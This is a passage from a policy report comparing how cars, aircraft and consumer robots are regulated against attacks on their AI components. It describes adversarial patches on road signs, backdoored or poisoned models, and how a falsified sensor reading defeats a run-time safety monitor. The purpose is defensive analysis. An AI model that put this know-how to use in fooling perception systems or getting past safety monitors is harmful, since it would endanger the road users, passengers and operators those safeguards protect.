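| The refrigeration attacks | Harm | A regular count of such incidents |

This is strong evidence that companies still sell connected robots without basic protection, but it can't show whether the share of such robots is rising or falling. If the share has stayed the same, the number of unprotected robots has grown with sales, and in that sense deployment has outpaced security. That is the most likely reading, but nobody has tested whether the share has stayed the same.

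Measuring the gap would not be especially difficult for household products. A consumer organisation could buy the ten best-selling robot vacuums every year, give testers the same number of hours, and publish how many lack a unique key, signed updates or an ownership check. It would need to keep one set of tests the same, because better tools will find more flaws even in unchanged products. It could then report the flaws to the makers and record how many they fix within 90 days.

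Testers of AI components would have to attack the finished machine and adapt when an attack failed. Such system-level tests are rare even in research. Consumer organisations cannot buy a robotaxi, so only the operator, or an authority with the power to demand access, could produce a series of such results.

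## How the car industry came to require cybersecurity

In Europe and many other places, car makers must show an authority that a new model is protected against attackers before they can sell it. This requirement took full effect for new cars in the European Union in July 2024, almost nine years after two researchers took control of a moving Jeep.

### The Jeep takeover

In July 2015, *Wired* magazine described how Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek had taken over a Jeep Cherokee while one of its journalists was driving the car. They connected to the car's entertainment and navigation system over the mobile phone network, and from there sent commands to the engine, brakes and steering.

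The entertainment system accepted connections from strangers, and a chip linking it to the car's internal network ran altered software without checking who had written it, so the attack did not require deceiving a trained model. Testers found the same kinds of flaw in household robots more than ten years later.

The researchers had first contacted Fiat Chrysler, the Jeep's maker, the previous October, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*. Company filings reportedly show that Fiat Chrysler had known of a possible flaw since January 2014. After the *Wired* article, it offered a software update to the owners of 471,000 vehicles. It then recalled 1.4 million vehicles at the urging of the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The New York Times called this the first recall of its kind, according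 to The Week's *Chrysler recalls 1.4 million vehicles after hack*.

Fiat Chrysler sent owners the repair on a USB stick, as The Washington Times (2015) reported. The company stressed that the attack had "required unique and extensive technical knowledge, prolonged physical access" to a vehicle and a lot of time. That was true of developing the attack, but once Miller and Valasek had developed it, they could use it remotely on other cars with the same system.

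US law requires a manufacturer to recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if the defect has not caused a crash, so NHTSA could act without a cybersecurity rule.

### Nine years to a condition of sale

Researchers at two American universities had broken into a car remotely by 2011, but the Jeep hack was the first to have such public consequences. That makes it a reasonable starting point for measuring how long the industry took to require cybersecurity.

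Many countries take their vehicle rules from a forum run by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Countries that apply one of its regulations accept one another's approvals, so a maker can get a model approved in the Netherlands and sell it in Japan. The website GlobalAutoRegs collects the forum's documents, including records of the drafting. GlobalAutoRegs' *Formal proposal for Guidelines on Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2017) dates from March 2017. By June, a task force was exchanging tables of threats and countermeasures, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155*. GlobalAutoRegs' *Cybersecurity* (2020) records that the proposal for a binding regulation followed in April 2020. The last two dates below come from VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*.

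| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | Jeep takeover and recall |
| March 2017 | Proposal for UN guidelines |
| April 2020 | Proposal for a binding UN regulation |
| January 2021 | Regulation 155 enters into force |
| July 2022 | The EU applies it to new vehicle types |
| July 2024 | The EU applies it to all new vehicles |
| June 2026 | Great Britain applies it to new vehicle types |

Writing the regulation took about five and a half years, and applying it to every new car in the EU took another three and a half. Some of the delay in applying it was unavoidable because carmakers settle a car's electronics years before it goes on sale.

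It took nine years to compel the slowest makers. Others could improve sooner, and some presumably did once they had seen drafts of the rule. But the rule covers only new vehicles, so a car first registered in June 2024 could still be on the road in 2040 without having met it.

### What Regulation 155 requires

A maker needs a certificate for its company and an approval for each vehicle type.

The certificate covers the maker's cyber security management system, which is how the maker finds, assesses and handles the risk of attack. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it sooner if the maker no longer meets the requirements. The system must cover suppliers as well as the maker's own staff, and it must cover each vehicle type until the last car of that type is out of use.

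To get a vehicle type approved, the maker must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" of the vehicle's parts, their interactions and their connections to outside systems. It must then protect the vehicle against the risks it finds and test those protections. The authority checks the documents and, alone or with the maker, tests a vehicle to confirm that it has the protections the maker documented. These tests cover only a sample of the protections, mainly those against the highest risks.

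The maker must keep looking for attacks and new flaws, including in cars already on the road. It must report to the authority at least once a year and deal with serious flaws within "a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation does not define in days. If its response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the maker's certificate, and the maker can then lose its vehicle approvals as well.

One authority may certify a carmaker while another approves its cars. In 2026 Germany proposed requiring the same authority to do both, but industry associations objected to the extra administrative work. The UN working group had not reached agreement by September, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

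An annex lists threats that every maker must consider, such as dishonest staff with access to servers, forged satellite positioning signals, malicious updates and passwords left over from development. The list does not mention trained models or road signs. A backdoor in a supplier's perception model would probably still count, because one entry covers software "engineered to enable an attack".

A sticker on a road sign is harder to match to an entry. The closest entries cover interference with sensors and manipulation of the information they collect, with the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The listed countermeasure for such physical manipulation is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, but a car maker cannot control access to a road sign.

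Makers must also consider any other relevant risk, and find a different countermeasure if the listed one is not enough. So a maker whose cars brake for stop signs arguably already has to assess the risk of altered signs. Whether it does depends on its engineers and the authority's staff. The regulation requires those staff to know about cybersecurity and risk assessment for cars, but does not mention attacks on trained models. In September 2026, the UN working group invited its members to consider a general update of the threat list.

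Outsiders cannot check how well any of this works. The carmaker submits its risk assessment and test results to the authority, which keeps trade secrets confidential. Authorities share approvals through a restricted database, and buyers see only an approval mark on the car.

### Models withdrawn from sale

The regulation took cars off the European market. Volkswagen dropped the Up, a small car, and the Transporter T6.1 van, and Porsche dropped the petrol Macan, Boxster and Cayman, according to Kaufmann (2024), *New EU cybersecurity rules push carmakers to shun old models*. Audi, Renault and Smart also planned to stop making older models. Porsche had confirmed the end of the petrol Macan in December 2023, citing the cost of converting it, according to CarSifu's *Porsche to stop sales of Macan in EU due to cybersecurity rules* (2023).

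Volkswagen's brand chief, Thomas Schäfer, said the company would have needed to fit a completely new electronic architecture, which was too expensive. Its van division added that the T6.1 was due to end soon anyway and that its successors were already on sale. The regulation seems mostly to have ended ageing models sooner. Mercedes-Benz reported no effect on its model range.

These withdrawals are good evidence that authorities can enforce a security rule against large companies. They don't show that the withdrawn cars were easier to hack than those that stayed on sale, because the makers gave up on proving compliance before anyone published a comparison. Owners could keep their cars, and Porsche planned to continue selling the petrol models in countries with looser rules.

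### Rating the risk of an altered sign

Regulation 155 does not prescribe a method for the risk assessment. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, by the UK approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, many makers use ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 cybersecurity standard whose requirements closely match the regulation's. Nassi and colleagues adapted the same standard to rate their attacks on Gemini.

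The following invented example applies the method to a stop sign with patches that are meant to hide it from a car:

1. **Asset.** The engineers decide what in the car needs protecting. The sign belongs to the road authority, so the asset is the car's own record of the signs ahead. What matters is its integrity, meaning that nobody has falsified it.
2. **Damage.** They describe what could happen if someone did falsify the record. In this case, the car enters a junction without stopping and hits a cyclist.
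3. **Attack path.** They set out how an attacker could cause that damage. Someone designs patches and sticks them on the sign, the car's model misses the sign, and no map or other check corrects the error.
4. **Impact.** They rate the damage to safety, finances, operation and privacy, each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. A life-threatening collision is severe.
5. **Feasibility.** They rate how easy the attack is. One common way is to add up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the car, opportunity and equipment it requires. A higher total means a harder attack.
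6. **Risk.** They combine impact and feasibility into a value from 1 to 5.
7. **Treatment.** They can avoid the risk by removing the feature, reduce it with protections, share it through a contract or insurance, or accept it and record why.

The method has a problem at the fifth step. The table uses example points from the standard's annex, with two assumptions about how long the attacker needs to make patches that work on this car.

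| Factor | Assumption | Up to a month | One to six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Varies | 4 | 17 |
| Expertise | Expert in machine learning | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the car | Public information only | 0 | 0 |
| Opportunity | Sign on a public road | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | Printer and rented car | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 11 | 24 |
| Feasibility | | High | Low |

On the standard's example scale, a severe impact gives a risk of 5 if attack feasibility is high and 3 if it is low. A carmaker could hardly ignore a 5 but might argue for accepting a 3.

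The difference depends on how long an expert would need to adapt patches to one car, and nobody has published that figure. The tests on commercial cars used ready-made patches, so they didn't measure it. Adapting the patches might take a weekend or might never work.

The points also don't account for attacks that work only some of the time. A stolen password normally works every time until someone changes it, but an adversarial patch might work on one approach in five, and only in bright sun. A company could add a success rate to its own rating scheme, but it would have to measure that rate on the whole car at normal road speeds, not just on the sign detector.

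The impact rating also depends on the whole car. If the car only shows signs on the dashboard, the driver can still see the real sign and stop. Engineers might then rate the impact as moderate, which would lower the risk to 3 or 2. A maker that later lets the same model control the brakes would need to redo the assessment, even if the model is unchanged.

To choose a treatment, the maker needs more numbers that it doesn't have. It can claim that comparing each sign with a map lowers the risk only if it knows how often the map is missing or out of date, and how often an attack would succeed anyway. If the maker relies on sign memory instead, the engineers should first rate fake signs as a separate threat, because the memory makes them more effective.

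### Standards for faults, hazards and AI

Car makers have separate standards for dangers that do not involve an attacker. A car might miss a stop sign for any of these reasons:

| Cause | Standard that mainly covers it |
|---|---|
| A failing chip corrupts the camera image | ISO 26262 |
| Snow covers part of the sign | ISO 21448 |
| The model learned from too few pictures taken at dusk | ISO/PAS 8800 |
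| Someone puts patches on the sign | ISO/SAE 21434 |

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well the driver could control it, and a higher rating brings stricter development requirements. The 2018 edition requires a company to keep its safety and cybersecurity teams in contact. The standard has no method for dealing with a manipulated AI model, and its ratings don't suit one very well, because how often a situation occurs in ordinary driving matters less when an attacker can choose where to attack.

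ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for example when a camera performs poorly in low sun. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying too much on the system, but it leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards. Graffiti that happens to cause errors in a vision model is a normal road condition, so engineers should test for it. Those tests will reveal little about patches that a computer has optimised to cause errors.

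ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI components, including their training data, testing and monitoring in use. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full standard needs. It is the most relevant of the three to the problem, because an evasion attack exploits the kind of weakness in a model's output that engineers look for when they follow it. But it covers errors and faults, not attackers, so engineers still need ISO/SAE 21434 to assess how much effort an attacker would make.

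That standard has no special method for trained models. Dividing the work between safety and security teams is sensible for a chip or a password, but it can leave a gap for a model that reads signs. The safety team may regard patches as a security matter, while the security team may look for open connections and forged messages and regard the model's mistakes as a safety matter. Regulation 155 does not clearly assign the problem to anyone either. It names ISO 26262, ISO/SAE 21434 and the forerunner of ISO 21448 as examples of standards an authority's staff should know, but not ISO/PAS 8800, which came out later.

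### Rules for cars that drive themselves

A driverless car has no human driver to notice a stop sign that its camera misses. On 24 June 2026 the UNECE forum adopted the first international rules for such cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions with the same technical requirements. Regulation 185 is for countries that use UN type approval, while Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own cars.

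Regulation 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security, says in *The UN GTR for ADS* that the rules require an automated car to be at least as safe as a competent human driver. According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on a safety case, the maker's safety management and monitoring in use than on tests with a fixed pass mark. This approach could suit defending against attacks on trained models, since makers could train a model to pass a test that uses one fixed set of adversarial patches. But it relies much more on reviewers to question the safety case's assumptions.

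The cybersecurity provisions in the new rules seem to build mainly on Regulation 155. AUTOCRYPT describes security as a duty that lasts for the car's whole life, consistent with Regulation 155 and with Regulation 156 on software updates. The UN working group was still reviewing the provisions in September 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs lists plans for at least two rounds of amendments.

Which attacks makers will have to report is still an open question. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would replace "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" with any cybersecurity threat identified to such an electronic control unit (ECU). This wording is broader because makers would have to report a threat before an attack succeeded. But the proposal also removes manipulation of the automated driving system's control channel as a separate item. An attack that uses patches on a sign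 leaves every control unit intact, so a maker could argue that it does not have to report it.

The United States does not require vehicles to be approved before sale. Makers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks compliance, as its head, Jonathan Morrison, explained in Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability*. None of those standards covers cybersecurity, and NHTSA's cybersecurity advice is voluntary. A Commerce Department rule bars certain vehicle software linked to China or Russia starting with model year 2027, but it concerns the software's supplier rather than its resistance to attack.

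NHTSA's main power is therefore the recall, which also applies to automated driving. In 2022 Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars because its driver-assistance software let them roll slowly through stop signs. NHTSA could presumably also treat a sign-recognition system as defective if attackers can easily fool it. There seems to have been no recall over an attack on a trained model, so nobody knows how easy the attack would have to be to count as a safety defect.

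The American rules may change. NHTSA has begun developing performance standards for automated vehicles, and in January 2026 it asked for comments on the draft UN technical regulation. A bill described in Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* would require manufacturers to write a safety case that includes a cybersecurity plan. Bilirakis's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026) proposed a version of the SELF DRIVE Act with a section on connected-vehicle security. Federal legislation on automated vehicles was still pending in June 2026, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

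### Are cars ahead of language models?

Security law is stricter for cars than for language models. A European authority can keep a car off the market if its security is inadequate, require the maker to fix protections that have stopped working, and withdraw approval if the maker does not. Developers of language models generally need no security approval before release.

These powers are not much evidence of how well a car's trained models resist attack. Language-model developers publish attack success rates for named models, but no car maker seems to publish comparable figures for a perception model. The best public results come from the tests on commercial cars, and they are anonymised. Those cars were sold in the United States, so Regulation 155 may not be the reason some attacks failed.

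Makers may run such tests in private and show the results to the authority. They also have a better reason for secrecy than providers of hosted models, because a car can remain vulnerable for months while they prepare and distribute a fix. But a maker could publish how often attacks succeeded, and under what conditions, without publishing the patches.

Recalls would also work less well for a trained model than they did for the Jeep. Fiat Chrysler could close the connection that Miller and Valasek had used and show that it was closed, but a manufacturer that retrains a sign-reading model can't show that the weakness is gone. A regulator would have to decide what counts as a repair, perhaps a lower success rate for attacks in a new round of tests or a separate check that stops the car when the model is wrong.

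The car industry therefore has stronger institutions than language model developers do, but much weaker public evidence about attacks on its AI components. Adding the missing tests for cars should be easier than creating an approval authority for AI developers. Regulation 155 already requires "appropriate and sufficient testing" before approval. An authority could reasonably interpret this to mean that if a car brakes for signs, its maker must let skilled attackers try to fool the finished car, adjusting their adversarial patches after each failed attempt.

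## How aviation approves machine learning and limits it in operation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs for the EU, does not yet accept trained models in functions where an error could destroy an aircraft. Its reasons come mainly from how aviation approves ordinary software.

### Why a trained network does not fit the software rules

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C. Developers start from what the aircraft must do, derive requirements for the software, and write code that meets them. They must be able to trace each line of code to a requirement and each requirement to a test. They must remove or justify any code that serves no requirement, because nobody has assessed what it might do.

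A trained network could pass these checks without anyone learning much about it. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so it is short and easy to trace, and a few tests can execute every line. But the network's behaviour comes from its weights, which no engineer wrote and which correspond to no particular requirement. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, identifies this missing link between the learned design and the required function as a gap in current certification.

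The checks become stricter as the possible harm increases. The table shows the usual limits for large aeroplanes and the models that EASA says it will accept at first.

| Assurance level | Worst effect of an error | Highest acceptable rate | Trained models accepted at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as losing the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours | None |
| B | Hazardous, such as a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | None |
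| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | Those that learned from labelled examples |
| D | Minor | No fixed number | Also those that learned from unlabelled data |

The rates apply to failures of a whole aircraft function. DO-178C relies on a strict development process for the software itself, rather than a failure rate, because code doesn't wear out. That process gives much less confidence in a trained network, so a developer might want to measure how often the network fails.

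Testing would take far too long to show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that λ is below one failure per billion hours, testers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night 342 years. A network that misreads one image in 100,000 makes a mistake about every 2.8 hours if it processes ten images a second. Combining several images helps, but less than it would if the errors were independent, because whatever confuses the network in one image is usually still there in the next.

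### Learning assurance

EASA's replacement for the missing traceability is "learning assurance", which EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* sets out. The developer has to justify the data and the training process as well as the finished software. For a camera system that helps pilots line up with a runway, the main steps would be:

1. The developer defines the operating conditions, such as daylight, visibility, camera blur and the angle of approach. The model's limits can be narrower than the aircraft's, so the crew might be allowed to land in fog but not to use the model there. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls this definition crucial, partly because it also determines which data the developer must collect.
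2. The developer writes requirements for the data. These cover its origin, accuracy and labelling, its protection from corruption, and how well it represents the operating conditions. For safety-related uses, the test images must not appear in the data used to train or tune the model.
3. The developer trains the model, records how, and shows that the process is reproducible. EASA does not currently accept models that continue learning in service.
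4. The developer verifies the model on the test images, at the edges of its operating conditions and outside them. This includes looking for adversarial inputs. Developers must also check that the model still works after they convert it to run on the aircraft's computer.
5. In service, the operator and developer record data to check whether the original assumptions still hold. If a new runway lighting system makes the images look different, they need to notice before the errors cause an accident.

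EASA also asks for a limit on how much worse the model could perform in service than in training. One formula in its guidance is

gap < √[(c × ln(2n/c) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples, c measures the complexity of the family of models, and δ is the accepted probability that the limit is wrong. With a million examples, a complexity of 10,000 and δ = 1%, the gap could be as large as 23 percentage points. A model with a 1% error rate in training would therefore be guaranteed only to have an error rate of at most 24%. Reducing the gap to one percentage point would take about 1.2 billion examples.

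EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for neural networks, and suggests a large separate test set instead. Both methods assume that images in service come from the same range of situations, in the same proportions, as those in development. An attacker who paints a pattern beside a runway breaks that assumption, so the formula's guarantee no longer holds.

### Where the rules stand

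This guidance is not yet law. On 10 November 2025, EASA formally proposed rules on trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU's AI Act. It planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation, according to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025). In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal.

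In June, EASA released a draft that extends its technical guidance to models trained by trial and error, AI based on written rules, and systems that act without a person present. The agency took comments on the draft until 12 August (EASA, 2026, *EASA releases latest issue of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence for comment*).

The industry standard that would give developers more detailed methods is also late. SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it, and will publish it as ARP6983 and ED-324 respectively. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE originally listed a publication date of 31 December 2025, the committee later aimed for June 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists 31 December 2026. The standard was still a draft in late October.

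Its first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, up to level C. It leaves out information security, which a separate report will cover. That report is also still a draft.

### What researchers proved about ACAS Xu

Mathematical proof can sometimes replace impractical amounts of testing. The best-known example in aviation is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft comes too close, it advises either no turn or a weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second) turn to the left or right.

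ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is too large for older aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, and together the networks take up about 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 internal nodes and takes five numbers as input, including the other aircraft's distance, direction and speed.

Every node applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If engineers know which nodes are passing numbers on, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic. But *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that n nodes can combine these two cases in 2ⁿ ways. For 300 nodes, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, far too many to check one at a time.

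*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that avoids most of this work. It searches for an input that would make the network break a stated rule. It first ignores the ReLU functions and solves the linear part, then repairs any nodes whose values don't fit. It also calculates the possible range of each node. For example, a node whose input must lie between 2 and 5 is always positive, so the program never has to consider the negative case. It splits the problem in two only after it has repaired the same node five times. If the search ends without finding a violation, the rule holds for every input in the stated range.

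| Rule | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "no turn" stays below a limit | 45 | Held for 41, ran out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "no turn" is never the worst option | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the network never advises "no turn" (two versions) | 42 each | Held for all |
| Advice is consistent in a particular situation (six rules) | 1 each | Held for 4, failed for 1, ran out of time on 1 |

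The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable because the networks were meant to favour the advice they had just given. The program found the violations, but people had to decide whether the rule was right. The proofs also have a small weakness, because the program rounds numbers to save time and its developers could not fully rule out a resulting error.

A proof of this kind is useful for security because it covers every input in the range, including any an attacker would choose. Such proofs are hard to produce for large networks. The ACAS Xu networks have only about 13,000 weights each, yet one of the rules took 50 hours to prove for a single network. Camera models usually have millions of weights and take in whole images. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) proposes a similar method for convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, but EASA still considers formal methods limited to local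 evaluations. For example, engineers might prove that small changes to one picture of a runway don't alter the model's answer, but they would learn little from this about how it handles other pictures.

### Checking the whole flight

A network can follow a rule to advise a turn whenever another aircraft is directly ahead, and the two aircraft can still collide. The turn might come too late, or the network might reverse its advice a second later. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) therefore aims to check whether the aircraft stay apart.

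In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) started from every possible near-collision, defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance and no time left before losing vertical separation. They worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier positions from which the networks' advice would have led there. If such a path reached back to a point where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, the system had failed to prevent a near-collision from a normal start.

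Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks, which kept the number of cases manageable. They could then run each network on a finite list of inputs, however large the network was. The method suits a controller with five inputs but would be infeasible for a camera with a million pixels.

When they couldn't prove that the rounded system was safe, they made the rounding finer until they found collisions in the original networks as well. These collisions occurred even though they had assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed instantly, and an intruder that only flew straight. They could guarantee safety for the rounded version only with tighter limits on the speed of the aircraft carrying the system.

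The result concerns an early prototype of the networks, so it doesn't show that the table-based ACAS Xu is unsafe. It shows that the earlier proofs established little about collisions, even though nobody had found anything wrong with them, because they covered single outputs and a flight depends on a long sequence of outputs. An attacker who could falsify the intruder aircraft's position would also invalidate the assumption of perfect sensors.

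### A simple controller that takes over

Engineers can also accept that the model will sometimes be wrong and limit the effects of its errors. In the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine. A much simpler controller, which engineers can verify thoroughly, serves as a backup. Switching logic monitors the machine and switches to the backup while the machine can still recover.

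The standard ASTM F3269 applies this idea to aircraft under the name run-time assurance. Its first edition, from 2017, was for drones, and a 2021 edition extended it to aircraft in general. The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement on its F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control and pulls up. It has saved several pilots who had lost consciousness or become disoriented.

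The moment to intervene depends on what the backup can do. Suppose a delivery drone is flying towards a building and its backup controller can only brake. The distance it needs is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t the delay before braking starts, and a the deceleration. At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the drone covers 7.5 metres before it starts to slow down and another 18.75 metres while braking. The monitor must therefore act at 26.25 metres, or earlier to leave a margin. Each additional tenth of a second of delay adds 1.5 metres. Feng and colleagues propose judging such safeguards partly by how fast they respond, which this example supports.

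This rule works whether a software fault, a backdoor or a planted sign has made the model steer the drone towards the building. Braking is a suitable backup for a drone that can hover, but an aeroplane would fall if it stopped in the air, so its backup has to be something like a climb or a turn.

### When the distance is false

The monitor is only as reliable as the distance it receives. If an attacker makes the sensor report more space than there is, the monitor acts at a reported 26.25 metres when the building is already much closer:

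| Distance overstated by | True distance when the monitor acts | Speed on impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 26.25 m | Stops just in time |
| 5 m | 21.25 m | 7.7 m/s |
| 10 m | 16.25 m | 11.0 m/s |
| 18.75 m | 7.5 m | 15 m/s |

In the last case the drone hits the building before it begins to brake. The monitor applies its rule correctly in every case, as RoboGuard's plan check would even if its map were wrong.

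A second sensor solves this only if its reading goes directly to the monitor. If the drone's perception model first combines both readings into one estimate, an attacker who fools the model also fools the monitor. With two separate readings, the monitor can use the shorter distance, so the attacker has to falsify both to hide the building.

The attacker can still stop the drone by making either sensor report a wall that isn't there. If the monitor instead uses the middle reading from three sensors, one false sensor can't hide the building or make the monitor detect one that isn't there. The third sensor adds cost and weight, which matters a good deal on a small drone.

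Redundant sensors also need to be independent under attack. EASA asks designers to check that the errors of redundant parts are uncorrelated. Two identical laser sensors might pass that check in ordinary weather but both register the same false pulse, so a laser and a radar would be a better pair.

### Aviation's security rules

Designers handle deliberate attacks through a separate process. DO-326A, or ED-202A in Europe, describes how to identify ways someone could electronically interfere with an aircraft's systems, estimate the effect on safety, and add and test protections. EASA added such assessments to its certification rules for large aircraft and helicopters in 2020.

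The process covers malware and forged data, but its definition of an attack generally leaves out physical attacks and radio jamming. It is therefore unclear whether the process covers a pattern painted beside a runway, just as it is unclear whether the car regulations cover a sticker on a road sign. EASA's guidance on machine learning partly fills this gap by covering evasion attacks, poisoned training data, and attackers who send a model many inputs to learn how it works. Developers have to document protections against these threats and verify that they work.

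EASA says that no commonly recognised security measure has proved effective in all cases, and that a model's protection may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. It therefore wants systems to fail safely when they meet an attack nobody foresaw. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, but it relies heavily on the run-time monitor.

The Part-IS rules apply to organisations instead of aircraft. They require companies to manage information security risks that could affect flight safety, and to detect, handle and report incidents. They took effect for designers, manufacturers and airports on 16 October 2025, and for airlines, maintenance companies and air traffic services in February 2026. These rules matter for trained models because someone could tamper with the training data at the developer's office before the aircraft flies.

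### Reporting mistakes in confidence

The aviation industry also learns from near misses. In the United States, pilots, controllers and mechanics can report them to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing a report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules, pays for the system but does not see who reported. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. EU law also protects people who report safety events.

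People have a reason to trust the system because NASA runs it and cannot fine them or take away their licence. A robot maker's own complaints department does not have this independence.

This kind of reporting could be particularly useful for attacks on trained models, because people can report something odd without knowing that it was an attack. A pilot might report that a landing aid briefly lost the runway, and ten similar reports from one airport would give investigators a reason to look for a cause there. Owners of household robots have no comparable place to report that a vacuum cleaner behaved strangely. Aviation reports can't provide an incident rate, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. Publishing details of a security flaw may also help an attacker before there is a fix.

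### Language models in industrial control

Operators of factories, power stations and water works also have to decide where to allow AI. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as the valves in a water works.

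The guidance says language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these systems. It advises operators to keep people responsible for them and to make sure the process can fail safely if the AI goes wrong. It recommends sending data out of the control network for analysis over giving an outside AI system permanent access to the network. An operator could then use a language model to summarise alarms or suggest why a pump is overheating, without connecting it to the pump's emergency shutdown.

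The advice is not binding, and it does not resolve the case where an operator follows a language model's suggestion because there are two minutes to act and no time to check it. The model has then effectively made the decision. EASA similarly warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

### Cost, delay and attackers

Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports that companies with limited resources may struggle to pay for all this. EASA replies that the effort should match the risk, and that a tool may need no qualification if someone independently checks everything it produces. That should help a company whose software suggests which aircraft parts to inspect much more than one whose model steers. The run-time monitor is the cheapest part to copy, since a distance sensor and a braking rule cost little compared with documenting millions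 of training images.

The complaint about slowness is harder to answer. The joint committee has worked since 2019 without publishing its standard, and the first edition will exclude the language models and self-teaching systems that robot makers are already trying out. Developers don't have to wait for the standard, because EASA can use its guidance to agree requirements for individual projects. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first approvals to be for systems that warn pilots they may overrun the runway, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. The delay also has a benefit, since a model that isn't yet approved for a critical function cannot cause a crash by performing it badly.

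The most serious objection to these methods is that many were designed for faults rather than attacks. Redundancy, for example, works best when parts fail independently, but an attacker may cause the same failure in both at once. The draft SAE and EUROCAE standard doesn't cover attackers. Aviation's methods still protect against attacks better than this suggests, because a formal proof covers the worst case in its range and a run-time monitor doesn't depend on what caused the danger.

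Both work best when engineers can state the danger in numbers, such as 500 feet between aircraft or 26.25 metres to a wall. Nobody has a similar rule for deciding whether the markings a camera sees are really those of a runway. For that kind of task, aviation currently protects itself mainly by keeping trained models out of the most critical functions. The authorities will need much better evidence from attack tests before they can safely relax that restriction.

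## European product law for robots and home devices

Most robots and home devices go on sale in the European Union without any authority examining them first, unlike aircraft, which need approval before they fly. The maker checks its own product against the law, signs a declaration that it complies and attaches the CE marking. Authorities mostly inspect products already on sale. For a long time these rules protected people from electric shocks and moving blades much better than from attackers. Newer laws are changing that, and the broadest of them is the Cyber Resilience Act.

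### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to nearly all hardware and software on the EU market that can connect to a device or network. It also covers the cloud service run by a robot vacuum's maker if the vacuum needs that service to perform one of its functions. A missing permission check in the service, like the one that exposed Shark vacuums, would count as a flaw in the product.

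The Act excludes cars that need type approval, certified aviation products, medical devices, marine equipment and products made exclusively for defence. Pavement delivery robots and hobby drones usually fall outside these exclusions, so the Act probably covers both.

Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. A maker will have to assess the risk of attack and design the product accordingly. Where relevant to that risk, the product must:

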